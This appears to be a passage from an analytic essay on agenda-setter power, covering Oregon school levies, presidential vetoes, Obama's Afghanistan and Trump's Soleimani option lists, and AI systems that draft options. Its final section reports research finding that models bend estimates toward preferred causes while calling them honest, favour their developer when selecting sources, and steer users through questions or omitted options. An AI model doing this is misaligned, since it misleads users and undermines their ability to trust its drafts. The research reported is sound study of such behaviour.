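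Ladha and colleagues estimated the size of this advantage from 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They assumed that all defaults too small to run the schools pose the same threat to voters, since the schools would close whether a refusal left $50 or $150 per pupil. They estimated the minimum needed to run the schools at $211 per pupil, when the average proposal was $957. Districts with defaults just below that threshold proposed 14.3% more than districts with defaults just above it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 4% to 25%. It also compares two defaults, so it doesn't measure how far either group's proposals were from what their median voters wanted.

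Above the threshold, the results don't fit the simple model, in which a higher default lowers the proposal as long as the default is below the median voter's ideal. Ladha and colleagues find that a 10% higher default went with a nearly 2% higher proposal. Together, their estimates imply that a district whose default was twice the threshold proposed about as much as one that could not open its schools. Romer and Rosenthal's theory makes no clear prediction once setters have to guess who will vote, and a lasting local taste for education could produce the same pattern. The Oregon results are therefore fairly good evidence that school boards gained from the threat of closure, but not that spending falls steadily as the default rises.

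Some districts closed their schools for months after a refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985) reports that voters in the town of Sandy refused three requests in one year. The school board then cut $114,000 from the budget and warned that the schools would close unless voters approved a $2.2 million levy, which would cost the average homeowner another $14. The levy failed by 35 votes, and the schools closed. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would have asked for slightly less.

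The margins of these votes also suggest that boards asked for a lot. If a board proposes exactly what the median voter wants and the default is zero, the proposal should pass easily. Everyone who wants more than the median voter should vote yes, and so should many who want somewhat less, since they still prefer the proposal to closed schools. In the 1971 sample, the average Yes vote at the first election was only 53.5%, close to what the setter model predicts for a board that asks for as much as a majority will accept. However, opponents of the levy may have been more likely than supporters to vote, which would narrow the margin even for a modest request.

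### State aid that voters overlooked

School boards may also have gained from money that voters didn't know about. In 1971 the state gave the districts in the sample an average of $229 per pupil. In *Asymmetric information and agenda control*, Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) developed an equation for school spending that allows for voters who overlook such aid. Ladha and colleagues based their model on this equation.

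Suppose voters are willing to support spending of $700 per pupil. If they know the district receives $229 per pupil in aid, they will approve $471 in local tax. If they don't, they may approve the full $700, and the schools will spend $929. Not knowing about the aid can also make rejecting the tax look worse than it is. If the tax base yields $100 per pupil, the district would still have $329 after a rejection, enough to keep its schools open. Voters who count only the $100 will think the schools would close.

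Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters acted as if they overlooked 97% of the aid, so a dollar from the state added about a dollar to school spending and barely reduced local taxes. They calculate that this oversight raised proposed spending by roughly 30%, and that in many districts the mistaken view of the default added another 14.3%. The data rule out fully informed voters, but voters may have taken account of as much as 40% of the aid.

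The estimate comes from spending and votes rather than from asking people what they knew, so it would also include any other cause of the *flypaper effect*, economists' name for the tendency of grants to add to spending instead of replacing local taxes. If voters were unaware of the aid, the boards benefited both from controlling what voters could approve and from voters' mistaken beliefs, which made refusing look worse than it was.

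In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986 and found a different result on aid. Large districts used aid to replace local property tax almost dollar for dollar, as informed voters might have wanted. But these districts still relied on low tax bases and implicit threats of closure to get more money than the median voter wanted to spend. The advantage from the default therefore doesn't seem to depend on hidden aid.

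Voters may have become better informed by then. According to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985), the legislature had changed the explanations on levy ballots in almost every session for 15 years. Lawmakers disagreed about whether longer explanations would inform voters or confuse them.

### When Oregon changed the default

By the time of Stevens and Mason's study, the default no longer depended only on 1916. A law that took effect in 1980 required districts that taxed above their base to ask voters for a new base. The number of districts that stayed within their base rose from about 30 in 1978–79 to 171 in 1985–86. A district's high default could now reflect its voters' current support for their schools, which makes differences between districts harder to interpret.

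In 1979 the legislature also required school boards to split their requests in two. The "A" levy covered the operating levy of a base year plus an allowance for growth, and the "B" levy covered anything above that. Voters could approve A and refuse B, which in most cases would keep the schools open without giving the board everything it wanted. Property tax levies still rose by 17.5% in 1980 and 20.5% in 1981, although the extra option should have let voters hold spending down. But the same law gave homeowners tax relief on A levies and new tax bases and none on B levies, so the episode can't show what the extra option would have done by itself.

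A clearer test followed in 1987. Ten years earlier, voters had rejected by more than two to one a "safety net" that would have let a district levy the previous year's amount plus 6% after two failed votes. They had also rejected three plans to raise every district's tax base to roughly its current budget. These rejections are puzzling if a better default protects voters. The Legislative Revenue Office found that fears of excessive spending and of losing local control had contributed to resistance to many such measures. The fear of overspending fits the setter model when the new default would exceed what the median voter wants, because a board can then keep the money without holding a vote. Some of the plans also came with new taxes.

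In May 1987, 56% of Oregon voters approved a safety net without automatic growth. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*, it let districts levy up to the last amount that voters had approved. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used this change as a quasi-experiment in *The twilight of the setter?*. Before 1987, the default was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. They find that the safety net "sharply limited" boards' ability to threaten voters with the default to get relatively large budgets approved.

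This is better evidence than a comparison between districts in a single year, because lasting local differences, such as a taste for education since 1916, can't explain the change in 1987. A statewide change in mood could still account for part of the result, since the voters who adopted the safety net may also have become less willing to pay for schools. In 1985 they had rejected a sales tax for schools by 643,022 votes to 183,307.

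### Boards that want what voters want

Some boards may win approval simply because they want what their voters want. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found signs of both this and setter power among 544 New York school districts in 1975–76. Boards in large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while those in small districts made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Stevens and Mason's findings on closure threats also concern large districts. In a small community, board members may know more about what their neighbours want, or find it harder to ignore them.

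School boards are usually elected, and an elected board that asks for too much risks losing office. Romer and Rosenthal raised this objection in 1978 and gave a partial answer. Running for a school board takes time and money, so candidates may mostly be people who care a great deal about schools. Board members would then have little to fear from challengers who want to spend less. Romer and Rosenthal also noted that a board might limit its requests to improve its chances of re-election. The Oregon results suggest that elections did not eliminate the boards' advantage, but they can't show how much larger it would have been if voters couldn't vote members out.

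### Repeated votes and turnout

Oregon voters often rejected budget proposals, contrary to the basic setter model. In the 1971 sample, 42 of the 111 districts failed to pass their first proposal. All 42 eventually passed a budget, most on the second attempt and four only on the fourth.

Those voters gained little by rejecting the first proposal. Among the 42 second proposals, 16 were the same as the first and three were slightly higher. Only ten boards cut their request by more than 2%. The average request fell from $985 per pupil to $973. Ladha and colleagues found no evidence that boards planned a series of falling proposals, as Romer and Rosenthal's theory of repeated votes had suggested they would, or that they learned much from a defeat. But with so few repeated elections, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

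The size of a request mattered to voters. Ladha and colleagues estimate that asking for $50 per pupil too much would reduce an average board's expected Yes vote at the first election from 53.5% to 44.6%. Yet boards that had lost often succeeded with nearly the same request, probably because different people voted. In a much larger sample, Romer and Rosenthal found that turnout was higher at the election that passed a budget than at the first one. Ladha and colleagues also cite Rubinfeld's 1977 study of a Michigan district where a budget failed and then passed unchanged. The main difference the second time was that more women with school-age children voted.

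A setter who can call another vote may therefore win without changing anybody's mind. That is impossible when the principal is one person. But in some Oregon districts, No votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, which suggests that some opponents gave in as closure approached. A manager could give in for the same reason if her team head keeps proposing the same plan as a deadline approaches.

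### The president's veto over spending

In US federal budgeting, Congress drafts the spending bills and the president can only accept or refuse them. Kiewiet and McCubbins apply the setter model to this arrangement in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* and predict that a president can use the veto to hold spending down but not to push it up.

The prediction depends on a low default. If Congress and the president fail to agree before the fiscal year begins, an agency's regular funding formally drops to zero. In practice, Congress almost always passes a temporary *continuing resolution*. By long custom, it funds the agency at last year's rate or at the rate in a bill that has already passed the House, whichever is lower. Kiewiet and McCubbins argue that the committee drafting the bills cannot credibly threaten to let funding lapse, because its own members rarely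 want agencies to close and the rest of Congress would punish the committee for such extortion. Oregon's voters had no similar protection against a low default before 1987.

Suppose an agency's default budget is 80 and Congress wants to spend 100. A president who wants 120 will sign a bill for 100, because a veto would leave the agency with 80. A president who wants 85 will accept at most 90, so Congress passes 90 unless it has enough votes to override him. The president can therefore use the veto to get less spending than Congress wants, but not more.

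Kiewiet and McCubbins tested this with budgets for 43 federal agencies and programmes between the fiscal years 1948 and 1979. They compared what the president had requested with what Congress provided. If the request was no higher than the final amount, they inferred that he wanted to spend less than Congress did, and otherwise that he wanted more. Their estimates imply the following effects on an agency's funding:

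| Change | When the president wanted less | When the president wanted more |
|---|---|---|
| President requests 10% more | +10% | +4.5% |
| Democrats hold ten points more of the House committee's seats | +0.1% | +2.0% |
| Congress decides in an election year | −1.6% | +3.4% |

When the president wanted less funding, Congress followed his requests almost one for one, and the estimated effects of party and elections could easily be due to chance. When he wanted more, his requests had less than half as much effect, and funding depended more on the politics of Congress.

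The record of vetoes is also consistent with this pattern. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in this period, none because it provided too little. President Carter vetoed a public works bill in 1978 that spent less than he had requested, but he objected that the projects it started would cost more in the long run. Later, President Reagan had considerable success in restraining domestic spending, but when he asked for 17% more for defence in fiscal 1986, Congress granted 1%.

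Presidents still had some influence when they wanted more spending than Congress did. In the simple model, their requests would have no effect in this case, but Kiewiet and McCubbins estimate a coefficient of 0.46, compared with 1.01 when the president wanted less. They suggest that presidents can also appeal to the public, trade favours, or bargain over the many items in a single bill.

The estimates treat the president's request as what he wanted, although he has a reason to understate it when he wants less than Congress. Kiewiet and McCubbins expect Congress to recognize the understatement and voters to dislike it. Sorting the cases by whether the request exceeded the final amount could also create part of the difference between the groups by itself, so they instead used the estimated probability that a case belonged to each group. Democratic presidents were more likely to want more than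 Congress, so the comparison is partly between presidents of different parties, who may also have differed in how well they bargained.

Programmes with a high default would provide a stronger test. Kiewiet and McCubbins cite farm price supports, which would revert to levels set by a 1938 law, far above those in force when they wrote. In that case, the model predicts that the veto helps only a president who wants to spend more than Congress. A reversal of the pattern for such programmes would be hard to attribute to party or to a general reluctance to spend.

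### Roll rates and missing proposals

The veto studies examine bills that reached the president. Political scientists use *roll rates* to find out whether party leaders keep bills from reaching a vote. A party is rolled when most of its members vote against a bill and the bill passes anyway. The roll rate is the share of votes on which this happens. If the leaders of the majority party use their control of the agenda to withhold every bill that most of their members oppose, their party should almost never be rolled.

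To see what a roll rate can reveal, suppose a legislature faces 100 issues, whose defaults are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The legislature's median member wants 50, the majority party's median member wants 60, and the minority party's median member wants 20. Whenever an issue comes to the floor, the legislature moves policy to 50. Most of the majority party opposes the change if the default is between 50 and 70, and most of the minority party opposes it if the default is below 50.

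| | Majority party rolled | Minority party rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Every issue gets a vote | 20 of 100 votes | 50 of 100 votes |
| Majority leaders withhold bills that most of their party opposes | 0 of 80 votes | 50 of 80 votes |

The minority party is rolled more often in both cases, so a gap between the parties is not evidence of agenda control. The majority party is nearer the median member of the legislature, so it would lose less often even if every issue came to a vote. A majority-party roll rate close to zero is more informative, but it could also mean that the party's median member wants nearly the same thing as the legislature's. If the party's median member wanted 51 instead of 60, the majority party would be rolled on only about 2% of votes without any gatekeeping. Party discipline can also lower the rate, because members may vote for bills they dislike when their leaders support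 those bills.

To rule out these explanations, a researcher would need to know where the default lay on each issue and what members really wanted. Voting records can help estimate members' positions, but they cover only the issues that came to a vote. In the example, the leaders exercise their power entirely by withholding 20 issues, none of which appears in the record.

Oregon's election returns similarly show the budget that a board put to the voters but not the smaller budgets it considered and dropped. Changes in the default can show that a board took advantage of its position without revealing which of those smaller budgets the voters would have preferred.

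## Case reports of officials and managers drafting options for leaders

There are unusually full accounts of how officials drafted the options for two decisions by American presidents, including some options they tried to leave out. In 2009 Barack Obama spent three months deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. In the last days of 2019 Donald Trump's advisers gave him a list of possible responses to attacks by Iranian-backed militias, and he chose to kill an Iranian general.

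### Troop numbers for Afghanistan

Three officers did most of the drafting of President Obama's options for Afghanistan in 2009: General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there; his superior, General David Petraeus; and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They wanted 40,000 more troops. If Obama rejected every option, the 68,000 troops already there would stay.

According to ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops*, McChrystal's October request offered three options: no extra troops, 40,000 more, or a far larger number that he must have known nobody would approve. An Associated Press summary carried by PBS (2009) instead gives a range from about 10,000 to about 80,000.

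Some people in the White House were surprised to find nothing between 10,000 and 40,000. The Progressive Policy Institute quotes a senior official who asked in a New York Times interview why there was no option of 25,000 and answered, "It would have been too tempting." The gap could have helped the military, because if Obama cared only about how far the number was from his ideal, he would have preferred 40,000 to 10,000 whenever his ideal was above 25,000. The setter in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* leaves out middle options for the same reason. But the official was guessing at the officers' motives, and they may have left out 25,000 because they believed that many troops would fail.

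Woodward (2010), in *Obama's Wars*, describes another missing option. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller force that would hunt the Taliban instead of protecting the population. General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, worked out a "hybrid" plan for him with 10,000 troops for raids and 10,000 to train Afghan forces. Mullen refused to let the plan leave the Pentagon. But Cartwright had already described it to Biden's staff, and when Obama heard about it, he ordered the Pentagon to present it. To keep the option from the president, Mullen needed the cooperation of everyone who knew of it.

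Obama also told the Joint Chiefs that he had been given one option "framed as three options" and wanted three real ones. On 11 November Mullen presented four:

| Extra troops | Plan | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | The largest force | Everyone had agreed that the troops were not available |
| 40,000 | McChrystal's request | The military's recommendation |
| 30,000–35,000 | McChrystal's request, with a decision on its last brigade put off for a year | Proposed by Robert Gates, the defense secretary |
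| 20,000 | Cartwright's hybrid | Gates and the officers said it could not achieve the mission |

Obama objected that two of the options were unrealistic and the other two were nearly the same. McChrystal agreed that the third option was just the second without its final brigade.

The option of 85,000 resembles the plans for 20 and 30 hires that a team head might add to a shortlist. It made the list longer, but whatever the officers intended, the president could not choose it. Unlike the principal in the theory of shortlists, who has to pick from the list she gets, Obama could complain and ask for another.

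The officers could not dismiss the hybrid plan so easily, because Obama was interested in it. Petraeus told him that a war game had shown that 20,000 troops would not be enough. Woodward writes that the war game was a four-hour discussion, and that Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, thought it went no further than ordinary staff analysis, though he had suggested holding it. Neither Blair nor Cartwright was at the 11 November meeting to point this out, and Obama said he would accept the result. The officers had failed to keep the plan off the list, so they used their control of information to discredit it. Obama later told Woodward that his decisions had not rested on any particular war game.

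The list of options is also uncertain. On the day of the meeting, the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options* (2009) described four options, ranging from fewer than 10,000 extra troops to 40,000. Woodward had meeting notes and more than 100 sources, so his list is probably closer to what Obama saw.

### The president writes his own option

Gates promised Obama another option on 11 November, but Woodward reports that it never came. On 27 November Obama and his staff spent nearly eight hours exchanging drafts with the Pentagon, and he dictated six pages of orders himself. The orders called for sending 30,000 troops and starting to withdraw them in July 2011. They ruled out nation building and a full counterinsurgency campaign, which would have aimed to protect the population across the country.

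Two days earlier, Gates had wanted 4,500 support troops and a 10% reserve on top of the 30,000. Obama calculated that this came to 37,500 and refused. He asked whether Gates could support 30,000, and said that otherwise he would send only 10,000 and "hope for the best". Gates agreed. Obama became the agenda setter by proposing one number and naming a default that Gates liked much less. The threat may have been sincere, since Obama had told his aides the same day that refusing the 30,000 would be easier for him politically.

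The military's position was strong too. Thomas Donilon, the deputy national security adviser, warned that Gates might resign if Obama sent only the 10,000. Colonel John Tien, an Iraq veteran on the White House staff, told Obama that he would probably have to replace McChrystal if he rejected the general's plan. The default was therefore worse for Obama than a shortage of troops alone, because he could also have lost his defense secretary or his commander by refusing the officers' options.

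Nobody knows how many troops Obama would have sent if he had been free to choose any number. In October he asked Gates why 15,000 to 20,000 would not be enough, and on 11 November he suggested starting with 25,000. If one of those numbers was his ideal, the officers moved the outcome by 5,000 to 15,000 troops. If he was only testing their arguments, they may not have moved it at all. He also allowed Gates a reserve of up to 3,000 for exceptional circumstances, and Gates hoped for at least 5,000 more from allied countries. Together these would bring the total to 38,000, close to McChrystal's request. Small Wars Journal's *Book review* (2010) describes Woodward's book as the story of a president who gave in to his military advisers.

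Obama changed the timetable much more. On the military's chart, the force would grow to 108,000 over 15 months and take six years to return to 68,000. A New York Times reconstruction reposted by the National Security Forum describes him pointing to the curve and asking for it to be "pushed to the left". He decided to send most of the troops within six months and begin withdrawing them a year after that. The officers seem to have had more influence over the number of troops, which Obama took from their list, than over the schedule, which he largely set himself. According to the Gazette, the military could then stress how much of McChrystal's plan Obama had endorsed, while some civilian advisers could say they had redrawn it completely.

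Obama took the figure of 30,000 troops from the bottom of Gates's range and copied six military missions from a memo by Gates. He also had a general on his own staff, Cartwright's analysis, and time for nine review sessions. A leader without that help would probably have found rewriting the options too much work and picked one of the four.

The president's side supplied much of this story. Outside the Beltway's *Obama Drove Afghan Strategy Debate* says that the long newspaper accounts published soon after the decision flattered Obama by showing him taking control. Woodward interviewed Obama and many of his aides, mostly on condition that he not name them as sources. But his book reports that Donilon and General Douglas Lute, Obama's coordinator for Afghanistan, thought the military was getting its way with the president and with them. They had little reason to invent that, because it reflects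 badly on the White House.

### The option to kill Soleimani

On 27 December 2019, about 30 rockets hit an American base in Iraq and killed a contractor. Six days later, American drones killed Qassem Soleimani, commander of the Quds Force, the foreign operations branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a New York Times report republished by Firstpost, top military officials had offered Trump this option as the most extreme response and did not think he would take it. The other options were strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities or Iranian-backed militias, according to Business Insider. The Week quotes the Times as saying that the officials "tacked on the choice" mainly "to make other options seem reasonable". The report republished by Firstpost adds that Pentagon officials have often offered presidents improbable options for this purpose.

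Padding the list with an extreme option cannot help the setter if the principal's ranking is fixed and nobody has demanded a longer list. She will ignore an extra option that she ranks below the others and choose one that she ranks first. The setter can gain only if the extreme option changes how she sees the rest, for example by making his favourite look like a moderate compromise.

An official who pads a list with an extreme option has to be very sure that the leader won't choose it. Suppose that padding raises the chance of getting his favourite option by 20 percentage points, and that he considers the extreme outcome 50 times as bad as his favourite is good. Padding is then worthwhile only if the chance that she picks the extreme option is below 0.2/50, or 0.4%. Friend, Karlin and Schulman, in *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, argue that bad military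 options should never reach any president's desk.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who drafted options for Trump as head of US Central Command, tells a different story in an essay adapted from his memoir, which Middle East Transparent reposted as *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran's ruthless general*. He had asked for a plan to strike Soleimani soon after taking command in March 2019. His staff set aside several schemes as impractical or too costly politically, and spent months refining the rest. On 28 December he sent his recommendations to Washington:

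| Target | McKenzie's position | What Trump decided |
|---|---|---|
| Militia supply sites in Iraq and Syria | His preferred choice | Approved on 28 December |
| Soleimani | On the list, but not preferred | Ordered on 29 December, if he went to Iraq |
| A Quds Force commander in Yemen | Forwarded without a recommendation | Approved on 29 December; the strike missed him |
| An Iranian intelligence ship in the Red Sea | Forwarded without a recommendation | Approved on 29 December; never attacked |
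| Air defences and oil sites in southern Iran | Forwarded without a recommendation | No approval mentioned |

In this account, the option was serious. McKenzie knew that Trump was very interested in Soleimani, so the evening before the briefing he wrote a paper about what might follow a strike. He warned that Iran would probably retaliate, but he did not advise against the strike. MSNBC reports that Mark Esper, by then the defense secretary, openly favoured killing Soleimani, and that military leaders told Trump this option would probably cause fewer casualties than the others. Its report warrants some caution because it places the attack at Tehran's international airport instead of Baghdad's.

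The accounts also disagree about when Trump decided. The Times says he rejected the option on 28 December and approved it a few days later, after watching militia supporters attack the American embassy in Baghdad. McKenzie says the order came on 29 December, before the embassy attack. The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020) fits McKenzie's timeline better, since it reports that Trump chose the option from a briefing slide in Florida just after the militia strikes.

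If the Times is right, the officials may have judged Trump's preferences correctly when they drafted the options, and the embassy attack may then have changed those preferences while the option was still available. McKenzie's dates make that explanation less plausible. General Mark Milley, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had also warned McKenzie that Trump might not be satisfied with the militia strikes.

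Both sides had reasons to shape the story. Officials who talked to reporters just after the killing, when many people feared a war with Iran, could distance themselves from it by saying they had never expected Trump to agree. McKenzie later defended the strike as the right decision, which is easier to do if the option was carefully planned than if it was a ploy that went wrong. His essay shows that Central Command had prepared the option seriously, but somebody in Washington may still have put it on the slide as padding.

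Leaving Soleimani off the list might not have stopped Trump, because a setter cannot easily hide an option the principal already has in mind. McKenzie saw evidence that others who wanted Soleimani dead had lobbied the White House directly.

The approval on 28 December attracted much less attention. McKenzie sent his recommendations by mid-morning and had permission for his preferred option by late afternoon. Trump may have wanted the same thing, or the draft may have steered him towards it. Nobody was surprised, so reporters had little reason to look into it. Many cases of successful steering probably go unnoticed for the same reason.

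### Shareholders and mergers

Shareholders voting on a merger are more constrained than either president was, because they cannot order another draft. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the directors must approve a merger agreement before shareholders can vote to accept or refuse it. The board is the agenda setter and can prevent a deal from reaching a vote. The default is that the company stays independent.

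Suppose a company's shares are worth $20 without a deal. One buyer offers $24 and promises to keep the managers, while another would pay $28 and replace them. If the board presents only the first deal, shareholders gain $4 a share by accepting it, when they could have gained $8. The second buyer can become a rival agenda setter by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders, but directors have ways to obstruct such bids.

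A shareholder vote on a merger would not reveal a second buyer that the company had rejected. American companies have to describe the negotiations behind a merger in the documents they send to shareholders, so a rejected buyer may appear there, but the company writing that account wants the deal approved.

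## Whether AI systems that draft options fit the theory

The manager wants six hires, but the team head gets ten because he wants more than she does, he knows roughly what she will accept, refusing his plan would leave her with nobody, and no one else can submit a plan. If an AI system drafts the plan instead, its influence on the outcome depends on the same conditions.

### Leanings in what a model offers

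A language model that drafts options can have setter power if it consistently favours some options over others for reasons the principal doesn't share. It doesn't have to want anything in the way a person does, though it is not obvious why its proposals would lean in any direction, since it has no career to advance.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for such leanings by changing a detail of a request that should not affect the answer. In one task, a user mentions a bet with a friend and asks for an estimate that is hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, money goes to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it is below; in others, the causes are swapped. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when the prompt doesn't mention a bet, so a model that ignored the bet would send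 money to the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Claude models often revised their estimate step by step until it favored the good cause, while stating in their reasoning that the estimate was honest.

Another of their tasks is closer to drafting options, because the model selects the items on a list. A research engineer with an interesting job at one AI company has a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One paper the model could list argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured leaving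 slightly more when the offer came from Anthropic. All the Claude models in this test leaned towards Anthropic, while OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their own company and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

A user who receives a list of papers, like a manager with a folder of plans, cannot see what is missing, even though the list is information rather than a set of options. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer. The other models almost never mentioned one.

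AI models can favor some options even when asked to pick at random. Betley and colleagues asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, to choose at random between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it. Giving the model a clock as a source of random digits lowered the correlation to 0.53, though the model often decided what the digits would mean only after reading them. A coin-flipping tool lowered it to 0.14. The ratings may partly reflect the model's estimate of what would be good for the friends, which would make the leaning less of a problem for them.

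These tests show that leanings exist, but they provide little evidence of how much the leanings matter in everyday use. Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases as small and some of the tasks as artificial. They also developed most of the tasks by testing Claude models first, so their results can't be used to compare different companies' models fairly.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 choices among hotels in New York, and presented each choice twice with the options in a different order. On identical tasks, the average price of the rooms they booked ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini, a much smaller model. Kireyev also estimated how much each model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale when a room costs about $250. Even within one model family, the estimates were $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500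 for GPT-5.4 Nano. The dollar amounts depend on how the prompt presents the hotels, but the ranking of the models is more stable.

The models also disagreed about brands. Of the 23 that responded to the hotels' attributes, 11 preferred each of five large chains to an otherwise similar independent hotel. That number fell to seven when Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood.

None of these preferences is wrong in itself, since some travellers want a bargain and others want the best reviews. But both could use the same model without knowing which of them it suits. If it drew up a shortlist of three hotels instead of booking one, its preferences would probably affect which three the traveller saw.

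A good record of recommendations doesn't prove that an AI system's preferences match the principal's. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, study a system that may misread a menu before recommending an option from it. They point out that its recommendations can all agree with what the principal wants even though its preferences differ from hers. For example, suppose she ranks three plans A, B, C, and the system ranks them C, A, B but overlooks C because of how it reads her request. It recommends A, her favourite. If its developers then fix the misreading, it will recommend C, her least favourite.

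### Consistent selection without an aim

A drafter with no stake in the outcome can still shift choices by always selecting in the same way. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Basic B**** Effect*, using data from 1,000 Facebook users. For each user, they drew 50 pairs of pages the user already followed and asked GPT-4o which page in each pair the user should follow next. Since the user liked both pages, a model with no leaning would have picked pages about as popular as those picked by a coin flip.

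GPT-4o's picks were more popular than that. They made users' choices less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations when the model had no information about the user, and by 0.08 when it had a profile. However, the profile also narrowed the range of topics, which fell by 0.31 standard deviations with a profile and by 0.21 without one.

In a second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and AI agents also chose for them. An agent that knew nothing about the person again picked much more popular items than people picked for themselves. An agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history picked more distinctive items than the person had, but its selections were less varied than the first agent's. Letting ChatGPT sort the catalogue barely changed how distinctive or varied people's own choices were, probably because they could still see all 150 items.

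The shift in the Facebook data is small for any one user, who may not mind it because popular pages are often popular for good reasons. It matters more when one model selects for a great many people.

### One model behind many departments

Suppose an organization has 25 departments, and whoever drafts each department's budget moves it 10 units away from what the head of the organization wants. If 25 people draft the budgets and each is equally likely to move theirs up or down, most of the errors cancel out, and the total will typically be off by about 50 units. If one model drafts all 25 and moves every one up, the total will be off by 250, even though no single budget looks any worse than one drafted by a person.

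A shared model can also weaken competition between drafters. If three departments submit rival plans to the manager but all use the same model, the plans may share its leaning, leaving her with, in effect, one agenda setter. If she asks another department to check a plan and it uses the same model, its check may share that leaning too.

A different model from the same company may favor different options. Kireyev found that two models from one provider were no more alike in their brand preferences than two from different providers. An organization that wants varied drafts would therefore have to test how its models differ, because it can infer little from their providers.

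### Knowing what the principal will accept

A human drafter learns what the principal will accept by working with her for years. An AI system with access to her past decisions, messages and edits might be able to estimate it much sooner.

*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) studies platforms that predict what a person would choose from a menu before deciding whether to show it to her. This steering makes records of choices misleading. Suppose that, given a certain menu, 50 of a hotel's 100 customers would choose a suite and the other 50 a standard room. The platform shows the menu to 80% of those it predicts would choose the suite and to 20% of the others. Then 40 people choose the suite and 10 choose the room, so it looks as if four out of five customers prefer the suite.

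Anyone who knew the platform's rule could correct for it by dividing 40 by 0.8 and 10 by 0.2, which gives 50 in both cases. The paper shows how to work out the rule by comparing several markets where customers' tastes differ but the rule is the same. A manager who sees only her own menus cannot make this comparison.

Stored information about a user can also lead a model to omit options, and so in effect make her decision for her, without any attempt to steer her. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. When the model's memory contained only neutral information, at most 3% of answers named one option without explaining the trade-off. When the memory recorded that the user liked short answers, this rose to between 3% and 38%, depending on the model.

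### Steering with questions

An assistant can influence a choice even if it never hides an option. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, model an assistant that steers a user only through the questions it asks. The user knows nothing about the available items at first. The assistant divides them into groups, and she picks the group with the highest average value to her. They repeat this with the group she picked until one item is left.

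Suppose there are four restaurants, worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to her, and the assistant's owner earns most from the one worth 6. The assistant asks whether she would like that restaurant or something else. The other three are worth 4.7 on average, so she takes the suggestion and never finds out about the one worth 10.

By questions alone, the assistant can lead her to the restaurant worth 10 or the one worth 6, but not to the other two. Whenever it divides a group, at least one of the new groups has an average at least as high as the old one, and she picks the group with the highest average. So she never ends up with a restaurant worth less to her than the average of the whole set, which is 5 here.

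The assistant can also spoil its own chances if it doesn't know her tastes. If it starts by recommending the restaurant worth 1, she refuses. If it then recommends the one worth 6, she compares it with the remaining two, which are worth 6.5 on average, refuses again, and ends up with her favourite.

Banchio and colleagues study how much an assistant is guaranteed to earn without information about the user's tastes. If it follows a fixed plan, it may earn almost nothing compared with an assistant that has this information. If it recommends one item at a time in a partly random order, it can earn at least 1/(n − 1) of what the informed assistant would earn on average, where n is the number of items. With four restaurants, that is one third, so information about the user's tastes could as much as triple what the assistant earns for its owner.

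The results change if the assistant can also leave items out. If the user takes whatever it shows her at face value, it should show her only the item that earns the assistant's owner the most. But if she might leave for an alternative whose value the assistant can't observe, it should give every item some chance of appearing, since any one of them might be the only one that would keep her. The setter who is unsure what the principal will veto offers a full menu for a similar reason.

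Banchio and colleagues present their model as a theoretical exercise, and the user in it is unusually passive. She judges each group only by its average and never wonders why the assistant asked a particular question. A real user can ask to see the best-reviewed restaurants first, or start again with another assistant.

### Lost skills and a worse default

If a manager refuses an AI-drafted plan, the outcome depends on what her staff can still do without the system. Suppose her ideal is 50, the system's drafts lean towards 100, and her staff can manage an outcome of 40 alone. The most she will accept is then 2 × 50 − 40 = 60. Several years later, the staff have come to rely on the system and the experienced planners have left, so a refusal would lead to an outcome of 10. The most she will accept has risen to 2 × 50 − 10 = 90.

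She can still refuse, and the system's leaning hasn't changed, but the outcome is now 40 units from her ideal instead of 10. She may not notice, because at each stage the draft is at least as good for her as what she would get by refusing it.

Skilled staff also make it easier for her to rewrite a draft that strays too far from her ideal. The following outcomes show how this protection works together with her veto:

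| | Default of 40 | Default of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting is as bad as missing her ideal by 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Rewriting is as bad as missing her ideal by 45 | 60 | 90 |

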